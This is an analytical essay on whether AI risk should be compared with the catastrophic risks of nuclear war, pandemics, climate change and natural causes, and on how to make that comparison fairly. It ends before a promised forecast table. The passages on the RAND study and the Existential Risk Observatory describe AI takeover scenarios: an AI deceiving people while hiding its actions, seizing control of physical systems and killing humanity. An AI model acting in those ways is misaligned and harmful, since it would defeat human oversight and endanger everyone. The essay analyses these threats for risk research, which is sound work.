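# Is "AI risk" the right frame? Comparing AI with the catastrophic risks that exist without it

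## The dispute and the words it uses

Researchers study several dangers that might kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation, including nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "AI risk" is the usual name for the danger from AI, especially the danger that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Some writers object to the name, or to the way of thinking behind it. They point out that nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens would exist even if nobody had ever trained an AI model, and that a public that hears mostly about AI may misjudge where the danger lies and what to do about it. Whether they are right depends on how a world with advanced AI compares with a world without it.

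The objection reached a wide audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who trained models at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Colleagues still at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

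Replies came within days. Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* suggested two other human activities that belong in the category: a current war in which one side holds the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and continued greenhouse gas emissions. A longer reply in The New York Times, Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, listed asteroids, pandemics, thermonuclear war, climate change, eruptions from the sun, ecological collapse and a sudden ice age, and looked to psychology to explain why AI frightens people more. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told the Times that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, much as they think flying is more dangerous than driving when the reverse is true. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for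 Artificial Intelligence, compared an AI that escapes a lab and kills millions with a virus that does the same, and said he would worry about the virus. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, complained of "a very particular frame" that predates the rise of modern neural networks and has not changed since.

This is a weak rebuttal of Coxon. He made a comparison, and refuting it takes some estimate of how large the other risks are, not just evidence that they exist. He also compared only human activities, so asteroids, solar eruptions and ice ages are irrelevant. Broad and Metz themselves report that NASA puts the chance of a humanity-threatening asteroid impact this century at essentially zero. Etzioni was talking about accidents that kill millions, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the death of everyone. A person could consistently think that a virus is more likely than AI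 to kill a million people and that AI is more likely to cause extinction. Hammitt's analogy has a different weakness. Long accident records show that people are wrong to fear flying more than driving, but no such record exists for superhuman AI systems, and people would fear something so unfamiliar whether or not it was dangerous.

The missing record also weakens Coxon's claim. He ranks AI above other activities but gives no figure for any of them. Broad and Metz do cite one, from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Hubinger's figure for AI is about three times as high and covers a tenth of the time. But the two men made their guesses six years apart, about somewhat different outcomes, and neither had anything like an accident table to work from.

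### Three different claims

People who say that AI is not the only danger may mean that a world without AI would still be unsafe, that worry about AI deprives other causes of resources, or that AI mainly makes existing dangers worse. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and they call for different action.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues most clearly that a world without AI is unsafe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) denies that the choice is between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". He argues that without superintelligence, humanity remains exposed to existential risk, which seems likely to rise as other powerful technologies arrive, and that a superintelligence that shared human aims could remove much of this risk. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must weigh the danger of an operation against the danger of leaving the disease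 untreated. This view can favour building AI, and Bostrom often concludes that it should be built fairly soon, perhaps with a short pause before full deployment. A reader can accept that a world without AI is unsafe and still reject that conclusion, because much of Bostrom's case for it rests on ordinary deaths, the 170,000 each day from disease, ageing and other causes. He also counts only the interests of people now alive. In the forum version of the paper, he warns that an overall judgement about the best timing would have to include factors he leaves out.

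David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how to keep people fed after a nuclear winter, a severe pandemic or a collapse of infrastructure. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) wrote that the charity's main funder had shifted its priorities toward AI safety and that ALLFED would have to cut its budget by half without new support. This is an instance of displacement, in which concern about one danger takes attention, money or talent away from another. He was raising funds, which is a reason for some caution, but he asked for a modest $800,000. He put ALLFED's yearly needs at less than 1% of what effective altruists and rationalists (two overlapping communities that fund much of the work on extreme risks) give to AI safety. He writes that AI safety should get more money in total than resilience, but he believes the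 next dollar would do about as much good if it went to food as it would if it went to AI safety.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the label "AI risk". They see AI as an amplifier that makes existing dangers more likely or more severe, not as a separate danger. Someone who classes an AI-assisted bioterrorist attack as an "AI risk" will look for the solution in the AI model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, although the world was badly prepared for pandemics before such models existed. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they treat a restriction on AI companies as more extraordinary when a milder alternative, such as investment in resilience, could deal with the same risk. They add that such restrictions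 burden the makers of a tool that criminals could misuse, and may deprive the public of its beneficial uses.

Someone can hold one of these positions without holding the others. Denkenberger agrees that AI amplifies other dangers. He expects it to heighten nuclear tensions, make pandemics easier to engineer and enable cyberattacks on electricity supplies. But he concludes that donors should spread their money over several dangers, and he does not object to the term "AI safety". Bostrom thinks that AI brings unprecedented risks of its own, which someone who regards it purely as an amplifier would deny. The positions can also lead to conflicting advice. A government that hurried to build superintelligence because the present world is dangerous might, for some years, add to the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor want society to withstand.

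### Whether anyone thinks AI is the only danger

The best-known public warning about AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in May 2023. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Critics objected to putting AI on a level with other dangers. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the statement was released. They asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing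 as a pandemic still under way, a nuclear threat that Russia's war in Ukraine had made imminent, and climate change, which the statement left out.

Their reply also shows how easily the complaints get mixed together. Before they ask which danger is more urgent, Lazar and colleagues argue that any harm feared from a rogue AI is far more likely to come, and much sooner, from a "rogue human" with AI's help, which is a point about amplification. They do not use Bostrom's argument. They write that the future of AI is perhaps more fully under collective control than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants systems of godlike power.

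Even the most pessimistic writers on AI acknowledge other dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they write that nuclear war and bioterrorism "are real threats" (*Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*). They single out superintelligence partly because a significant fraction of the world economy goes into making AI more capable, while investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses. This spending is a reason to expect the danger from AI to grow quickly, but it doesn't show how large the other dangers are.

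The research literature is broader still. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord's *The Precipice* tries to survey every existential risk to humanity and estimate each one. His later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, has a part each on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. In it he judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the nuclear risk had risen. (Broad and Metz cite the talk as a recent blog post, but it dates from 2024.) ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* divides the possible causes of extinction into external threats, such as an asteroid, and human-made ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk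 and grouped them by shared references. Of the ten clusters they judged relevant, one was about AI; others dealt with climate change, pandemics, governance and food security. But they also found that many of the field's early scholars were particularly interested in AI, which gives some support to DeMoss's remark about an old frame.

Some lists of catastrophic risks give AI a very small place. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), the Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026 concentrates on five risk factors: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. The five do not include AI escaping human control entirely.

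So the critics' objection is stronger when aimed at the habit of speaking and calculating as if the alternative to AI were free of risk than when aimed at the literal claim that AI is the only danger. People in the industry often trade estimates of "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody is expected to also estimate the probability of such a catastrophe in a world without AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, is unusual in making even a rough comparison when he calls doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The analogy with Russian roulette, which Bostrom criticises in several writers, also leaves out the risk of the alternative, since a person who declines to play is perfectly safe.

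How much the omission matters depends on the sizes involved. Suppose that AI carried a 10% chance of human extinction over the next decade and everything else together carried 0.1%. Leaving out the smaller number would then mislead no one. Over a century, and for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the two numbers might be much closer, and a p(doom) quoted alone would give a false picture. (These figures are only for illustration.)

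### The terms

Two of the terms describe outcomes. A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity or sets civilisation back worldwide. Many studies set the threshold at the death of 10% of people within a few years. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests and starved a billion people would pass that threshold. Covid, which Ord says may have killed more than 25 million people, falls far short of it. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if few people died. Jehn and colleagues trace the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, and say a 2008 volume he co-edited made "global catastrophic risk" prominent.

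Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of recent years would lead to extinction, so nuclear war may rank near the top of a list of global catastrophes but well down a list of existential ones. The word "doom" blurs the distinction between the two, because some people use it to mean literal extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

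*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system that far surpassed the best mathematicians but could not plan a military campaign or run a company would not qualify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that current models are becoming superhuman in many capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying they are becoming superintelligent.

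The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 9.5% chance over a century.

A *state risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Every further year with large nuclear arsenals, for example, is another year in which someone might use them. A *transition risk* is concentrated in a single change, such as first switching on a superintelligence that nobody can correct. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where the second term is "step risk", and takes "transition risk" from Ord. Waiting increases the total state risk but may reduce a transition risk if people use the time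 to prepare. The distinction is probably neater than reality, and Bostrom allows that superintelligence might arrive through many gradual advances with no single launch.

*Baseline risk* is the chance of a stated catastrophe, over a stated period, in a stated world without advanced AI. An example would be a 2% chance of a global catastrophe before 2100 in a world whose governments had stopped AI development for good. *Added risk* is the chance of the same catastrophe with AI minus the chance without it:

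added risk = P(catastrophe with AI) − P(catastrophe without AI)

If AI raised that 2% to 5%, the added risk would be 3 percentage points. If AI lowered it to 1% through better vaccines and earlier warnings, the added risk would be −1 point. A p(doom) includes the catastrophes that AI causes but leaves out any that it prevents, so it is neither of these quantities. Suppose AI had a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe but halved the 2% chance from everything else. The p(doom), with "doom" used loosely to mean a global catastrophe, would be 5%, and the added risk would be about 4 points.

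## Choosing the outcome, the period and the world without AI

The risk AI adds is the chance of a catastrophe with AI minus the chance without it. This difference is meaningful only if both chances refer to the same event over the same years, and if whoever calculates it has described the world without AI. Public arguments about AI and other dangers often fail to meet one of these conditions. A fair comparison has to meet six requirements.

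1. Use the same outcome for every danger. In October 2026 a commission of 35 specialists set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* measured threats by the healthy years of life that people stand to lose before 2100. According to Mixnews' *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026), the preventable loss is 23.1 billion years for obesity, 10.4 billion for malicious use of AI, and 9.35 billion for nuclear war and the famine after it. Yet the commission judged that only nuclear war and malicious AI could cause human extinction by 2100, as Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports. Someone who cites the total for obesity in reply to a warning about extinction has changed the subject.

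2. Use the same period. Two dangers with an identical hazard rate of 0.1% a year will look very unequal if one person quotes the first for the next ten years (about 1%) and another quotes the second for the next 75 (about 7%).

3. Describe the world without AI. Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contains an extreme example. If 3,000 molecular biologists without moral restraint already gave civilisation a 99% chance of ending within 20 years, a murderous superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. In a world where that chance was 1%, the same machine could add up to 99. A claim about how much danger AI adds has no definite size until someone states the starting point.

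4. Count each catastrophe once. The Lancet commission put AI-made bioweapons under AI and gave natural pandemics a heading of their own. In a 2024 assessment for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the RAND Corporation, put natural and engineered pandemics together. (This is Anu Narayanan, not Arvind.) A person who took the AI figure from one list and the pandemic figure from the other would count the same engineered virus twice. Nuclear war invites the same mistake. The Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026 lists weapons of mass destruction and military AI separately, according to Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), and a nuclear war that began with bad advice from an AI system would fit under either.

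5. Count the dangers AI removes as well as those it adds. Even *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long study of how AI could lead to human extinction, allows that safe and powerful AI might lower existential risk. An argument that includes pathogens designed with AI but leaves out vaccines designed with AI will overstate the added risk, and one that includes only the vaccines will understate it.

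6. State the uncertainty. The Lancet commission had decades of data on obesity. No worldwide attack with AI has ever happened, so for that threat the researchers asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a measured record of good predictions (Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026)). The forecasters' answers showed "wide divergence", according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. It would be a mistake to conclude from 10.4 and 9.35 that malicious AI is slightly worse than nuclear war, and the commissioners themselves warn against reading their figures as a ranking.

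### Extinction or billions of deaths

The choice of outcome matters especially for nuclear war. RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate as possible routes.

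They found that humanity would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the places with the most fuel would send up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Vermeer still calls such a war cataclysmic. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group of modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, and another who expect less soot and a milder outcome.

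The biological route worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. To cause extinction, an AI would still have to find and destroy the communities that cut themselves off. The team did not rule out this route to extinction but could not determine whether it was likely.

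Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND team calls this "a true extinction threat" in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, but admits that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

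On any of these routes, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The study puts no probability on this, so it can't be used to rank AI against other dangers. A Los Angeles Times column that cites the study, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), makes a more confident claim than Vermeer, who wrote of extinction by AI that "it is not absurd to say it could" happen.

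In November 2026 two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who describe themselves as long-standing proponents of technological progress, argued that extinction is the wrong test for AI safety. They pointed out that RAND dismissed the nuclear route because the world has too few warheads to cause extinction, not because AI could never start a nuclear war. An AI that started a war killing hundreds of millions or even billions of people would still not count as an extinction threat. They also found RAND's assumptions uneven, because its imagined AI can secretly take over enough of the chemical industry to overheat the planet but cannot make more bombs.

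The first criticism is right about policy, since no government should accept an AI that might kill two billion people. It is less damaging to the study, which set out to test a claim that some people do make. Nate Soares told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means everyone, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". The second criticism, about method, is harder to answer. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are difficult to produce in secret, which may justify part of the difference, but a comparison of routes should give the AI the same abilities on each.

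In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues that RAND understated the danger. It says that those who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. It says an AI that gained control in a similar way could kill the remaining humans later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also asks why an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers would keep to the three routes they thought of. One commenter replied that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone.

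The Rotterdam figure is a poor guide because the German army was already deep inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and the dispute is about whether an AI could acquire anything equivalent to that army. But the Observatory is right that RAND's test would miss an existential catastrophe in which humans permanently lost control but few died.

The best case for keeping extinction separate from lesser catastrophes comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. In the version that Globaia takes from Ord, a war that kills 99% of people brings a dark age lasting centuries. But about 83 million of today's 8.3 billion people would survive to rebuild, and their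 descendants might live for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and, because it allows no recovery, prevent every later generation from existing.

This argument relies on giving weight to people who do not yet exist. For someone who counts only people alive today, the second war adds 83 million deaths to the first war's 8.2 billion. The argument also relies on the survivors recovering, but the RAND team warned that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so a war that killed 99% of people could be the first stage of extinction.

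People reasonably disagree about which standard to use, so it is better to make the comparison for both global catastrophe and existential catastrophe than to argue for one. Each comparison also needs a stated threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a proposal to call any disaster that kills 10 million people a global catastrophe. Covid would qualify under that definition, but not under the 10% threshold. Even the definition of "extinction" varies. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a well-known forecasting tournament defined it as a fall in population to below 5,000, which might leave enough people for the recovery that Vermeer has in mind.

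### Ten years or a hundred

A longer period raises the total for a state risk but need not raise it for a transition risk. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats nuclear war as a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as a transition risk. Suppose that nuclear war has a 0.3% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. Suppose also that someone will build superintelligence within ten years, and that doing so has a 10% chance of causing one. (I chose these figures only to show the arithmetic.)

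| Period | Nuclear war, at 0.3% a year | Arrival of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% | 10% |
| 35 years | 10% | 10% |
| 100 years | 26% | 10% |

Under the same assumptions, AI is more than three times as dangerous as nuclear war over ten years but less than half as dangerous over a hundred. If superintelligence arrived in 2050 instead, a ten-year comparison would show no transition risk from it.

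The right-hand column stays at 10% only because the example treats the danger from AI as a single event. Ord defends something close to this view when he says that a true existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment in history. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also considers an "accumulative" danger, in which smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold. If every decade of more powerful AI brought a separate 10% chance of catastrophe, the total over a century would be about 65%, and the risk from AI would remain higher than the risk from nuclear war in every row.

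A ten-year period is reasonable for deciding which emergency to prepare for first, but it is too short for deciding whether to delay superintelligence by several decades, because most of the nuclear risk that built up during the delay would come after the first ten years.

### Three versions of a world without AI

"A world without AI" can mean a world in which nobody ever developed modern AI, one in which AI stays at today's level, or one that goes on to develop every kind of AI except superintelligence.

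A world that never had modern AI would still have dangerous biotechnology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon in the 1990s without AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that if a supervirus is possible, people without AI might invent it later. In that case, the risk AI adds depends heavily on the period considered. AI that brought the virus forward from 2060 to 2030 would account for all of the virus's danger before 2040 but perhaps little of it over a century, unless people would have used the extra 30 years to build defences. A world without AI would also still face the threat of war, with the same nuclear arsenals but no AI to help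 choose targets.

This version is useful for working out how much AI has already changed the world, but nobody can choose it in December 2026. Developers have released many models for anyone to download, and no law could recover every copy or erase researchers' knowledge of how to train them. Armies have adopted AI too. The Los Angeles Times column says that the US military relied on AI when it identified a primary school as a target at the start of the Iran war, and that the attack killed as many as 180 people.

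Governments could still try to hold AI at its present level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, propose a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI and preserve access to current, safe applications. Laboratory methods in biotechnology would still improve under such a treaty, and people would get better at using the AI models they had. Some already try to use them for dangerous work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Anthropic says it blocked a request for help with making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful.

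The risk of war could also change. The same article quotes RAND's finding that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", and its warning that this might change if governments put AI models into the chain of decisions. They could do that with today's models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how an AI arms race between two nuclear states, or a cyber advantage for one of them, could make a first strike more likely. A treaty might calm the race if both sides trusted it, but could make it worse if either suspected the other of breaking it.

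Governments could also allow every kind of AI except superintelligence. A system that surpassed every virologist but could do little else would still be legal, because it would not count as superintelligence. It might design vaccines or pathogens, and the danger would depend largely on whether the vaccines or the pathogens reached the public first. Armies could keep developing autonomous weapons and AI advisers for their commanders. The ARCHES study argues that AI can become a source of existential risk well before it reaches general human-level ability, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave some of the risk from AI in place.

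AI can seem to add a lot of danger or very little, depending on which of these worlds it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100 is 2% in a world that never had modern AI, 3% if AI stays at today's level, 5% with everything short of superintelligence, and 6% with superintelligence too. The added risk is then 4, 3 or 1 percentage points, depending on which of the first three worlds is the baseline. A government considering a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose should use the 3-point figure, and a government considering a ban on superintelligence alone should use the 1-point figure.

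## How large the danger without AI is thought to be

Researchers estimate the baseline risk mainly by looking at how long humans have already survived, modelling how a disaster would unfold, or asking specialists and skilled forecasters for probabilities. Survival records give the firmest estimates, but only for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, which appear to be the least likely to cause extinction. Estimates for nuclear war and engineered pathogens depend on disputed models and personal judgement, and some differ by a factor of several hundred.

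### What the survival record shows

If natural disasters often destroyed species like ours, humans would probably not have lasted this long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this reasoning to estimate how high the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, *μ*, could be. They assume that *μ* has stayed constant, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, a species would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, and the researchers conclude that the true rate is probably lower than this. The same calculation for the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

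An upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 0.01% over a century. The limit based on our own species' record is about 0.1% a century. A looser limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, which the researchers consider almost certain, is 0.7% a century. The real danger may be far smaller than any of these limits. Fossils record 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. At that rate, the chance of one in any given century is about 0.0003%.

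People can only look back on a history in which humans survived, so a long record could reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine this bias and find it small. If extinction usually came quickly, most species that lived to develop science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a short history, but ours is long. The limit would be badly wrong only if a species needed nearly 200,000 years to become capable of science and had almost no chance of getting there sooner. The researchers find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

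The old record applies less clearly to people living now. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute objects that the calculation ignores how ancient hazards interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or on grain from another continent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. But they point out that, given the old limit, anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern life has made the danger at least 14 times greater.

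Baum's objection is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. Cities and states are only a few thousand years old, so two million years of human survival is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a disaster. The objection is weaker for extinction, because modern people also have advantages their ancestors lacked, including much greater numbers and homes on every continent.

Natural disasters that fall short of extinction are much more common. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a rise in sea level, a very large volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a geomagnetic storm, and estimates that each happens at least once every few hundred years on average. An event that happens once every 300 years on average has about a 28% chance of happening in any century. But the article counts economic losses of several trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, so its disasters need not kill 10%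 of humanity. In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people, about 0.01% of the world's population, in a single year within the next decade. Even the 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of people then alive, would not meet the 10% threshold.

The historical record is too short to help much in estimating the risk of nuclear war. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in the 81 years since 1945. By the standard that gave 1 in 870,000 for nature, this makes only rates above about 2.8% a year unlikely. At 2.8% a year, the chance of such a war within a century would be 94%.

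Forecasters ran into the same difficulty in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, according to the Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Most of them counted no nuclear catastrophes, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some also tried to count near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, but then had to guess how close each had come to war.

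Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to argue that human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. If just 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and checking it requires a model of a nuclear war's effects.

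### The nuclear winter dispute

In the worst projections, most of the victims of a nuclear war starve in a nuclear winter. Burning cities, factories and oilfields send up smoke. If enough of it reaches the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail far from the fighting.

Two teams of modellers disagree about how severe the effects of a nuclear war would be. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they think one between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect the fires to produce less soot, which would spread less widely and have milder effects. The disagreement therefore starts with the soot, before any modelling of crops or food trade, because famine follows only if the smoke rises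 high enough.

The dispute about smoke has a large effect on the baseline risk, even among people who agree on how likely each war is. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, so on Xia's figures even a war between India and Pakistan would be a global catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that such a war has a 6% chance of happening this century and a war between Russia and the United States has a 3% chance. If Xia's team is right, both wars count and the risk is about 9%. If Reisner's team is right and the smaller war falls below the threshold, the risk is 3%, or lower if the larger war would also kill fewer than 830 million people.

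No war has tested either model. The tournament's forecasters asked whether soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from burning cities, and noted that the results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season. Some were also suspicious because much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control. The researchers' politics cannot settle physical questions such as how high smoke rises, and the team that raised this concern, quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, admitted that it could not tell whether the campaigning had led to frightening models or resulted from them.

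The dispute matters less for the risk of extinction, because even five billion deaths would leave more than three billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with whatever came next.

Climate models raise a similar problem at their extremes. In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, a narrower range than before, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. But ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which carbon dioxide at about three times today's concentration could break up a type of low cloud and add another 8°C. Ord considers direct extinction from climate change very unlikely. Kemp and colleagues (2022) counter that researchers have barely explored the worst cases,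 and Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that some earlier work understates the grounds for concern.

Engineered pathogens are harder still to model, because the most dangerous ones do not exist yet. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. They feared that such bacteria would evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that robust probabilities are not possible here. He cites both a paper that calls the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" and Ord's figure of 1 in 30.

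### What forecasters say

The best-known forecasts are from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of this and engineered pandemics for about 3. He gave nuclear war 0.1%, and most of the remainder went to other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones. Without AI, his total would be about 7%.

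Ord says his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics think Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and climate change are too high. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophic risk produced a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, but it too relied on subjective guesses about future technology. Ord described a rise in nuclear risk in his 2024 talk, but even a fivefold increase would add only 0.4 percentage points to his total.

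The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to improve on individual guesses by having participants debate. It ran from June to October with 169 participants, some of them experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, and the rest superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Later the organisers merged the teams, and participants debated again and revised their forecasts. Most spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

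The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-run questions they rewarded the participants who best predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The table below shows the median forecasts for 2100, with Ord's estimates for comparison. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, over a period that runs to 2120. In the nuclear and AI rows, the "experts" are specialists in that row's subject.

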